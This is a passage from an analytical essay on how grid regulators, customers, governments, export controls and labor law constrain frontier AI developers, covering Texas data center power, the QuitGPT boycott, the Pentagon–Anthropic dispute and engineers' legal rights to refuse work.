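FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid, which has few connections to other states. Elsewhere it shares authority with the states, which have traditionally decided how retail customers connect. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to take charge of connections above 20 megawatts to interstate transmission lines. He wanted data centers to be connected faster, particularly those that bring their own power or agree to cut their use.

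By the summer of 2026, FERC had ordered six regional grid operators to show that ordinary customers wouldn't pay for the expansion, according to Index.vn's *Texas power grid reform could boost bitcoin miners turned data center operators* (2026). Such a rule can raise a developer's connection costs, but it gives nobody a general right to refuse a connection.

PJM faces a more immediate shortage. In its December 2025 auction for the year beginning in June 2027, it bought about 6.6 gigawatts less capacity than its reliability target required, even though the price reached the maximum allowed. The next month its board adopted a plan that would still let new large customers connect during the shortage, but they would have to either bring their own generation or accept power cuts before a shortfall became an emergency. The board also planned a special purchase of power from new plants.

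### Generating power on site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant. A large gas plant costs roughly $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, which may be less than a tenth of what the campus and its chips cost, so paying for private power can be cheaper than leaving the chips idle. But the makers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill, so some developers use many small engines or turbines, which often burn more fuel for the same electricity. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators in case some fail.

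These generators need air permits, which Texas can issue quickly. The Texas Tribune reports that Misae Gas Power applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 megawatts, at a data center outside San Antonio. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality approved them on January 14. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* describes how OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene avoided a longer review by first obtaining a minor air permit, which regulators normally use for much smaller polluters.

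Larger plants need a fuller review, but opponents have had little success against them either. In February 2026 the environmental commission approved 90 gas turbines for Project Matador, a data center campus near Amarillo, according to Hester (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen reports in *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* that the commission denied every request to challenge the project's air permits. But a permit doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the plant.

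For part of 2026, Abbott also restricted this alternative by telling the environmental commission to pause permits for data center projects. The commission had resumed its reviews by mid-November (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*), while large data centers were still waiting for ERCOT. A pause on grid connections alone may push developers toward gas, which would give turbine makers and fuel suppliers more leverage over them.

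Connecting directly to an existing power plant is harder, because the plant may already serve other customers. In 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data center take more power directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The next year Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed on a larger supply delivered through the grid. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 protects the grid's access to existing plants in emergencies. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) notes that this rule doesn't apply to a new generator that opens together with a data center.

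### What utility regulators can govern

Utility regulators can deny or delay a connection because it would overload a line, and they can set terms so that households don't pay for the connection. Their legal duties concern reliable service, fair rates and equal treatment of similar customers, not what a customer uses its computers for. In the letter, Abbott asked about subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbors and ownership, but not whether a site would train AI models or how safe those models would be.

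A commission would probably exceed its authority if it refused power to a frontier developer because it feared the developer's next model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The commission would normally need a new law to act on such a fear. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, distinguished grid policy from AI harms in his campaign for the U.S. Senate. He supported Abbott's grid order, but proposed separate legislation to hold data center operators criminally liable for chatbots that endanger children.

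Opponents of AI could still ask regulators to enforce reliability rules strictly, which would delay developers. But a developer can satisfy those rules by paying for a substation, accepting power cuts during shortages or building a power plant. The largest AI companies can meet them more easily than smaller competitors, so strict rules might change who builds data centers more than how many are built.

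## Customers and national governments

Customers can withhold cooperation from a frontier developer more easily than employees can, since canceling a subscription doesn't mean giving up a salary. But while demand for AI is growing quickly, developers can often replace the customers they lose. National governments are customers too, and they also control exports, visas and the law.

### Who pays the developers

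In March 2026 OpenAI said it was earning about $2 billion a month and that businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from individual subscribers. Anthropic has relied more on businesses, which accounted for about 80% of its revenue in 2025. A consumer boycott is therefore a bigger threat to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which is more vulnerable to losing corporate buyers.

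Both developers need cloud companies more as suppliers than as customers. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, invests in it and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. If Amazon withdrew, Anthropic would lose computing capacity as well as sales.

An individual can switch chatbots in minutes, but a business that has built a model into its software has to adapt its instructions, test the replacement and check its security. Businesses are therefore slower both to join a boycott and to return after one. Many make switching easier by using several developers' models through one cloud service.

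Growth protects developers from all but very large boycotts. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. At that pace, losing a fifth of its revenue would have set the company back about two and a half weeks. A developer short of chips may lose even less, because it can use the freed capacity to serve other customers.

### The campaign against ChatGPT

The best-known consumer boycott of 2026 was QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organizers first objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political committee supporting President Trump. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28 from the day before.

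Removing an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many of the people who removed it may never have paid. By early March the campaign's organizers said more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only signed up or shared the campaign's messages. If all 1.5 million had canceled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month, or 1.5% of its revenue.

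OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Employees were protesting at the same time, so the concession can't be attributed to the boycott alone.

That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. This was a success for people who wanted to reward Anthropic's position on military contracts, but it didn't help those who wanted to slow AI development, because the money went from one frontier developer to another. Slowing the field would take a boycott of all the leading developers, and many people use these companies' models through an employer's software, which they can't cancel.

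Corporate buyers have influenced how AI companies handle confidentiality more than how they handle safety. In 2023 Samsung and several banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, partly because confidential information might leak. OpenAI later introduced a business version and promised not to train on its customers' data by default. Few large companies are publicly known to have rejected a frontier model because of its possible effects on the wider world. The Pentagon, the most prominent customer to set conditions in 2026, wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

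### What governments can withhold

A national government supplies developers with much more than contracts. The table describes the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

| What the government supplies | Who decides | How soon a refusal takes effect | How a developer can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Departments, within budgets that Congress sets | Days for new work, months for systems in use | Sell to other customers |
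| Export licenses | Commerce Department | At once for new shipments | Foreign developers can rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use domestic ones |
| Visas | Congress, the president, immigration officials | Months | Hire people already in the country or open offices abroad |
| Federal land | The departments that manage it | Before construction | Build on private land |
| Energy permits | Federal and state regulators | Months or years before a site opens | Choose another site or power source |
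| Subsidies and tax relief | Congress, state legislatures | The next project | Raise private money |
| Legal permission | Congress, regulators, courts | At once after an order, but a new law can take years | Sell the product elsewhere |

Most of these refusals raise a developer's costs without stopping its work. In September 2025, for example, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visa applications. The fee is a lot for a small company, but little for one recruiting a researcher who earns millions.

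Withdrawing legal permission can work faster. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it changed its privacy controls. In June 2026 American officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such orders restrict who can use a model, but the developer can continue training the next one.

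### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

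Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI was not yet reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, though he accepted that they might eventually prove critical to national defense. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Lovely quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei told employees that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analyzing bulk data.

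The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect military systems from sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

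On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That threatened Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon's own business. Its main agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about a third of 1% of the company's annualized revenue at the end of March. But Amazon and Google are military contractors, and Anthropic rents chips from both. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing capacity it needed to train and run its models.

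The formal designation was narrower and, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Microsoft decided it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects, but Palantir had to stop using Claude in its military software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

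The announcements still worried other buyers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026, but its total revenue kept growing quickly. A court order that suspended the measures on March 26 probably helped it keep customers.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

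OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. The War Department later listed eight companies that had agreed to supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". On August 31 officials announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

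By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official in charge, expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said relying on a single model had been a mistake. The transition took more than six months even with the government's full support, so Anthropic had some leverage at first. But it had already promised to keep supplying Claude during the transition, and it had no technical way to switch off or alter a model it had delivered.

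Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't keep AI out of military work. It might have done so if the other leading developers had insisted on the same limits, though an agreement among them could have raised antitrust problems.

The government also had something to lose. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer systems, and officials soon wanted it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were still waiting in June for instructions on using it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 later that month because of the dispute. A supplier that has lost one kind of work can regain leverage by developing something the customer can't easily get elsewhere.

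### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company brought two cases. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing official policy. She struck down one of the designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

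On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so it wouldn't perform some military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government's lawyer had argued in May that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might add new limits later (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

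The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work, including work by contractors, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

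Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In July, a defense bill in Congress included language against designating a domestic company a supply risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Without such a rule, a company considering refusal has to weigh the loss of its other customers as well as the contract.

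### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, which lets it restrict chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The government withholds other companies' products from Chinese developers. It can prosecute violations, so it doesn't have to persuade Nvidia to give up the sales.

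The export controls stop new legal chip shipments to China at once, but chips already there keep working for years. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before the rules changed, and some rent computing capacity in other countries.

Others buy from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as an intermediary, and that the conspirators had used dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

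China is also developing replacements, but its chipmakers can't buy EUV machines and have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Chris McGuire, a former American official who supports the controls, forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the export controls, so this figure doesn't measure their effect. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models' answers, which takes fewer chips than training a leading model from scratch.

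The United States and China have each withheld cooperation from the other. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, but Chinese officials at times discouraged companies from buying American chips. China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and machines need, then suspended its broadest limits as part of a trade truce. The United States had to consider what China might withhold in return when using its leverage over chips.

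### Other countries with chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the theory of state leverage closest to Piven's. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that states with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). In 2012, for example, the banking network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

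Both theories trace power to dependence. Piven asks how people with few power resources can use that dependence, whereas Farrell and Newman study states that already have courts, police and money. A state can order a company to withhold cooperation, so it avoids much of the coordination problem that strikers face. It still needs the right laws and a hub that others can't bypass.

The Netherlands has such a hub in ASML. The Dutch government has never allowed the company to ship an EUV machine to China, and it later restricted exports of some older machines. It acted partly under American pressure, and the restrictions were costly because China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025.

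Taiwan could do more immediate damage by restricting TSMC's exports, but it relies on the United States for weapons and on chip sales for much of its income. In September 2025 its government announced limits on chip exports to a weaker country, South Africa, in a dispute over Taiwan's diplomatic office there, then suspended them within days.

Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chipmaking materials, including the light-sensitive films used in lithography. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of three such materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers avoided a serious interruption by drawing on stocks, finding other suppliers and developing domestic ones. By the time Japan eased the controls in 2023, its customers had a lasting reason to depend on it less.

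South Korea's chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory. But SK Hynix and Samsung both run large memory plants in China that need American equipment, so the United States could retaliate by restricting that equipment if Korea withheld memory from American developers. None of these countries can use its chokepoint freely, because each depends on the others' machines, materials or protection.

### Can a dependent government still refuse?

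The Pentagon could credibly refuse to work with Anthropic because other developers were ready to replace it, but refusing to work with any developer would be much harder. Michael's policy of using several models reduces the Pentagon's dependence on each supplier, but its dependence on the industry grows with each military system that adopts AI.

A government that halted AI investment would also risk a recession, and developers know this when they negotiate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates AI's contribution, since the category includes more than AI and companies imported much of the equipment.

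Governments also worry that if they withheld cooperation, a rival country would continue developing AI. An agreement between the United States and China could reduce this fear, much as a coalition removes alternatives in Emerson's theory, but each country would need a way to check that the other was complying.

A government that depends on AI still has the legal power to ban a product, tax it or, as Hegseth threatened, compel a company to supply it. How much the government harms itself by using these powers depends on how many alternatives it has kept. An agency that can still do its work without AI for a few months can refuse an entire industry's terms, but one that has dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it may have to accept those terms.

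## Legal limits on collective refusal

Suppose ten engineers at a frontier developer think a model in training is dangerous and want to jointly refuse to work on it. The U.S. Code (2018) bars courts from ordering an individual to work, and British law has a similar rule. But both countries let employers fire people for many kinds of collective refusal, so the engineers' leverage depends partly on whether the law protects their jobs if they refuse.

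American lawyers call a stoppage "unprotected" when the employer may fire people for taking part, even if the stoppage is legal. In Britain, strikers normally break their employment contracts, and their protection depends mainly on whether a union called the strike for a permitted reason and followed the right procedure.

| What the engineers might do | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resign | Legal | Legal, after any notice period |
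| Strike over pay or hours | Protected, but the company can hire permanent replacements | Protected after a union ballot and notice |
| Strike to end a customer's contract | Probably unprotected | Probably unprotected |
| Strike for a right to decline projects | Uncertain | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| Slow down or refuse some tasks | Unprotected | Protected after a ballot and notice, but the company can withhold pay |
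| Refuse dangerous work | Protected only for abnormal dangers at the workplace | Protected if the danger is serious and imminent |
| Join a union's strike against a supplier to put pressure on their own employer | Illegal for the union to organize | Unprotected |
| Report the danger to a regulator | Depends on the state, the job and the danger | Protected if the report meets legal tests |

### Whom American law protects

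The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their working lives. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold.

The act excludes supervisors. The National Labor Relations Board's online text, *National Labor Relations Act*, defines them by their authority over other workers, such as the power to hire, transfer, suspend or promote. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act* explains that job titles don't determine who is a supervisor. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the board held that people can also be supervisors if they use independent judgment to assign work, or to direct it and answer for the results. The Supreme Court has separately excluded managers who shape company policy.

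A technical lead who decides which engineer runs which experiment might therefore be a supervisor, and a chief scientist almost certainly falls outside the act. The company could fire either for joining the stoppage. The researchers who are hardest to replace are often senior, so some of the people with the most leverage have less legal protection than their junior colleagues.

### Protests about a product or a customer

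Engineers who count as employees must still act for their "mutual aid or protection" to be protected. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read this phrase broadly enough to include appeals to lawmakers and the public, but said that some causes are too remote from workers' interests as employees to be covered.

The board's lawyers applied that limit in a case at Microsoft. In 2024 two employees organized a walkout, vigil and fundraiser at the company's headquarters over the war in Gaza and Microsoft's business with Israel. They went ahead after security repeatedly told them to move off the property, and Microsoft fired them. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concluded that the firings were lawful. The invitation linked indirectly to an older petition that included a demand about employees' safety, but the lawyers didn't think this made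 working conditions an aim of the protest. The employees also argued that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, its finances and eventually their pay. The lawyers found this connection too weak and cited earlier decisions that the act doesn't cover efforts to influence a company's product or general direction.

Engineers who demanded only that their employer stop training a model would be trying to do that. They would have a better case if they also demanded something for themselves, such as protection from discipline for reporting safety problems. But according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), written by lawyers who represent employers, the workplace demand must be a real aim of the protest, not an afterthought.

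The Microsoft memo isn't binding, but it indicates how the board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, will probably treat similar ones (Decker, *September 4, 2026*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* thinks a board under another administration could decide differently.

The board is likely to become less favorable to protesters. It regained enough members to decide cases in January 2026, and since August 7 it has had three Republican members and one Democrat, according to Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026). By custom, the board overturns important precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. The general counsel wants to overturn *Home Depot* (2024), which protects a protest even if improving working conditions is only a minor aim. Troutman also expects the board to reconsider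 when two companies count as joint employers, the issue in the Google contractors' case against Accenture and Google.

Workers can also lose their jobs for warning the public. In 2012 Bobby Reed, a technician and union negotiator at the Texas utility Oncor, told state senators that the company's new electricity meters were burning up and damaging homes. He had warned Oncor that he would testify if it didn't reach a deal with the union. Oncor fired him. In April 2026 an appeals court ruled in *Oncor Electric Delivery Company LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (Rao, 2026) that the National Labor Relations Act didn't protect him, because he had said nothing at the hearing to connect his criticism with a labor dispute. The court relied on a 1953 Supreme Court decision about television technicians who had attacked their station's programs without mentioning their own dispute with it.

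An engineer who tells a newspaper that a model is dangerous without mentioning a dispute over working conditions would be in much the same position as Reed. The rule disadvantages people motivated by the public interest, since they have less reason to mention their own pay or conditions.

### Bargaining, slowdowns and dangerous work

If an AI developer's engineers had a union, the company would have to bargain with it over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), a union may raise other subjects, but the company can refuse to discuss them and the union can't hold up an agreement over them. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company didn't have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on workers. An AI developer would probably have to bargain over layoffs that followed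 from dropping a model, but not over whether to build the model.

Engineers might prefer to stay at their desks and keep their salaries while working slowly on the parts they object to, but they would lose the act's protection. *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* explains that courts have excluded partial stoppages and some repeated short strikes from the right to strike, on the reasoning that employees can't take full pay while choosing which of their duties to perform. An American version of the secret "research strikes" that DeepMind's organizers discussed would therefore be unprotected.

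The law makes a narrow exception for dangerous work. Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, leaving work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at the workplace isn't a strike. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* gives the example of a spray-painting shop with a defective ventilation system. The Supreme Court requires objective evidence of the danger, and employers often dispute it. In the NLRB's *TNS, Inc* (1999), the company argued that its workers had never faced abnormal health risks and that it could therefore replace them permanently. Section 502 probably wouldn't protect engineers who stop work because their model might help someone make a biological weapon, since that risk doesn't make their workplace dangerous.

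### Allies, contracts and replacements

The engineers could have more effect if other workers joined them, for example by refusing to service the cloud company that hosts the model. American law forbids unions from organizing most such secondary boycotts, in which workers pressure one company to influence another. The ban applies even when the motive is political. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that their union had organized an illegal secondary boycott. Unions may still hand out leaflets asking customers to stay away.

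In a separate case that year over the same protest, the Court refused to let an employer stop the dockworkers with an injunction while an arbitrator considered whether they had broken their contract. It relied on the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which Congress had passed to stop judges from breaking strikes. American courts could therefore make the union pay damages for the boycott but had limited power to order the dockworkers back to work.

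Union contracts often prohibit strikes while the contract is in force, and employees who strike anyway can lose their jobs. Most AI researchers at frontier developers have no union contract, so this restriction would apply to them only after they won one.

Workers can lose their jobs even in a fully protected strike. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that a company may keep the replacements it hires during a strike over pay or conditions. When such a strike ends, replaced strikers go on a list for future openings, as Smith (2016) explains in *NLRB Limits Right to Permanently Replace Strikers*. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2016 that a company can't use replacement to punish strikers, but Kaltenbach, who represents unions, argues in *When It Comes to Economic Strikes* that the right to strike remains an illusion for most workers. The threat of replacement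 is weaker against leading AI researchers than against most strikers.

Employers can't permanently replace people who strike over the employer's violations of labor law. Labor Notes' *The Hows, Whys, and Whats of ULP Strikes* (2022) therefore recommends trying to organize a walkout around such violations. If a developer illegally fired one of the ten engineers for discussing pay, the others could strike over the firing with much less risk. That might be the safest way to protest a dangerous model, though an indirect one.

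These rules largely support Piven's view that law keeps people from using the leverage they have. Employers can replace strikers, and workers can't use some of the tactics that would hurt employers most. But the same laws also protect employees without a union who walk out over a cold workshop, whom an employer could otherwise fire at will.

### What British law counts as a trade dispute

British unions also owe much of their power to legislation. In 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let a railway company sue a union for losses from a strike. Parliament gave unions immunity from such claims in 1906. The current immunity, in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, applies only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer, mainly over matters such as terms of employment, duties, dismissals or discipline.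 Without immunity, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike and claim damages of up to £1 million from the largest unions.

A strike against government policy has no immunity, and a strike over an employer's choice of customers probably has none either. In *BBC v. Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse to take part in such broadcasts.

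His suggestion matters for DeepMind, where staff want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking the employer to write its demand into workers' contracts. But in 2003 the Lords held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a genuine trade dispute, because they were objecting to what their employer required them to do. An engineer who refuses to adapt a model for weapons targeting can make a similar argument. A demand that Google stop selling to the Israeli military, whoever does the work, would be much harder to defend.

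Even with a valid dispute, the union must hold a secret ballot and give the employer notice. The Employment Rights Act 2025 shortened strike notice from 14 days to 10, which still gives a developer time to save its work and bring in staff from other offices. The Act also doubled the period a successful ballot remains valid to 12 months, removed a 12-week limit on strikers' protection from dismissal, and provides for abolishing the rule that at least half the members must vote. Union members who walk out without their union's backing generally can't claim unfair dismissal.

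British law permits partial stoppages after a ballot, so engineers could openly refuse to work on one model and continue with the rest of their duties. But their employer doesn't have to accept partial work, and can withhold some or all of their pay.

### Compulsory recognition and DeepMind's argument

A union can call a strike without being recognized by the employer, but recognition gives it a legal right to bargain. The procedure has several steps:

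1. The union asks the employer in writing. The employer has 10 working days to respond, and if it agrees to negotiate, the two sides have another 20.
2. If that fails, the union applies to the Central Arbitration Committee, which checks that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit are members.
3. The two sides agree on the unit, or the committee decides it.
4. If most of the unit's workers belong to the union, the committee can order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it usually arranges a ballot.
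5. If the union wins but can't agree with the employer on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure. It can't impose a pay deal.

The 2025 act made the ballot easier to win by removing the requirement that at least 40% of the whole unit vote yes. In a unit of 1,000 people, a vote of 300 to 200 in favor would previously have failed but would now succeed. Disputes over the unit's scope can still take time. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached that stage this autumn. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reported that the committee would hold a hearing on October 29 and expected to decide by November 20.

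DeepMind has reportedly argued that staff can't bargain over contracts and technologies. This is largely right where union recognition is compulsory, because the law then requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, unless both sides agree to include more. But the legal definition of a trade dispute covers more than these subjects, so a union might lawfully strike for a right to refuse certain work, even though Google has no duty to bargain over it.

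### The right to enter workplaces

Since October 30, 2026, British unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces to meet and recruit staff. According to Stan, employers that keep refusing access can face fines of up to £500,000. The right doesn't cover organizing strikes.

The union Prospect announced an access agreement with Google three days later. The agreement lets the union speak to Google's more than 7,000 British employees in person and online, and hold sessions in the company's offices. Prospect had reached a similar deal with Meta in September, covering about 5,000 people. Google said it made the agreement to comply with the new law while preserving its "direct dialogue" with staff, as Kelly (2026) reports in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

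Prospect hopes to sign up enough people to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. Those topics don't include which models Google builds or sells, but the access right makes organizing easier for employees who might later want to raise that issue. In this case, the government has increased workers' potential power rather than suppressing it. In the United States, a bipartisan bill could also strengthen new unions by sending stalled first-contract negotiations to binding arbitration. The House passed it in June 2026, but Troutman considers its chances in the Senate uncertain.

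### Contracts, stock and visas

An engineer who is safe from dismissal may still face a lawsuit. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but saw the risk of being sued under DeepMind's lifelong ban on disparagement as different. Steinhorn reports that she found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause.

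British law voids any contract term that would prevent a legally protected whistleblowing report. This protection doesn't cover other criticism, so an engineer who opposed a lawful military contract on moral grounds might still have had to rely on Google's promise not to enforce the clause. In the United States, the labor board ruled in 2023 that employers can't offer most employees severance agreements with broad bans on criticism. Troutman says the board's new majority will probably revisit its rules on severance agreements.

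Confidentiality agreements are usually easier to enforce than bans on criticism, because they protect trade secrets. Under a 2016 federal law, Americans can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The law doesn't let them publish a model's design to show that the model is dangerous.

An engineer who strikes may lose less stock than one who resigns, because a striker remains an employee and may keep earning shares, depending on the terms of the company's stock plan.

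Visa rules give foreign workers who strike some protection. Under American regulations, H-1B workers don't lose their status merely for joining a strike. In Britain, an employer must normally stop sponsoring a skilled worker who takes more than four weeks of unpaid leave in a year, but time spent on a lawfully organized strike doesn't count toward that limit. Neither rule helps foreign workers fired for an unprotected protest.

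### Reporting a danger instead of stopping work

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

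These rules protect people who make reports, but not people who refuse to work. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify for protection, and a contractor or someone who went straight to a newspaper would not. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees and protects those who refuse to take part in illegal activity. But training a dangerous model can be legal, so the law may not protect an employee who refuses to do it.

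In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered reports of violations of the AI Act since August 2026. British law is wider in one respect, because it protects reports of a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It can also protect an employee who takes reasonable steps to prevent a serious and imminent danger to other people. In 1999 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that these other people could include the public, in a case about a chef who had refused to cook food he considered unfit to eat. An engineer could cite that decision shortly before a dangerous model is released, but it would be much harder to argue during training that the danger was imminent.

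### When companies refuse together

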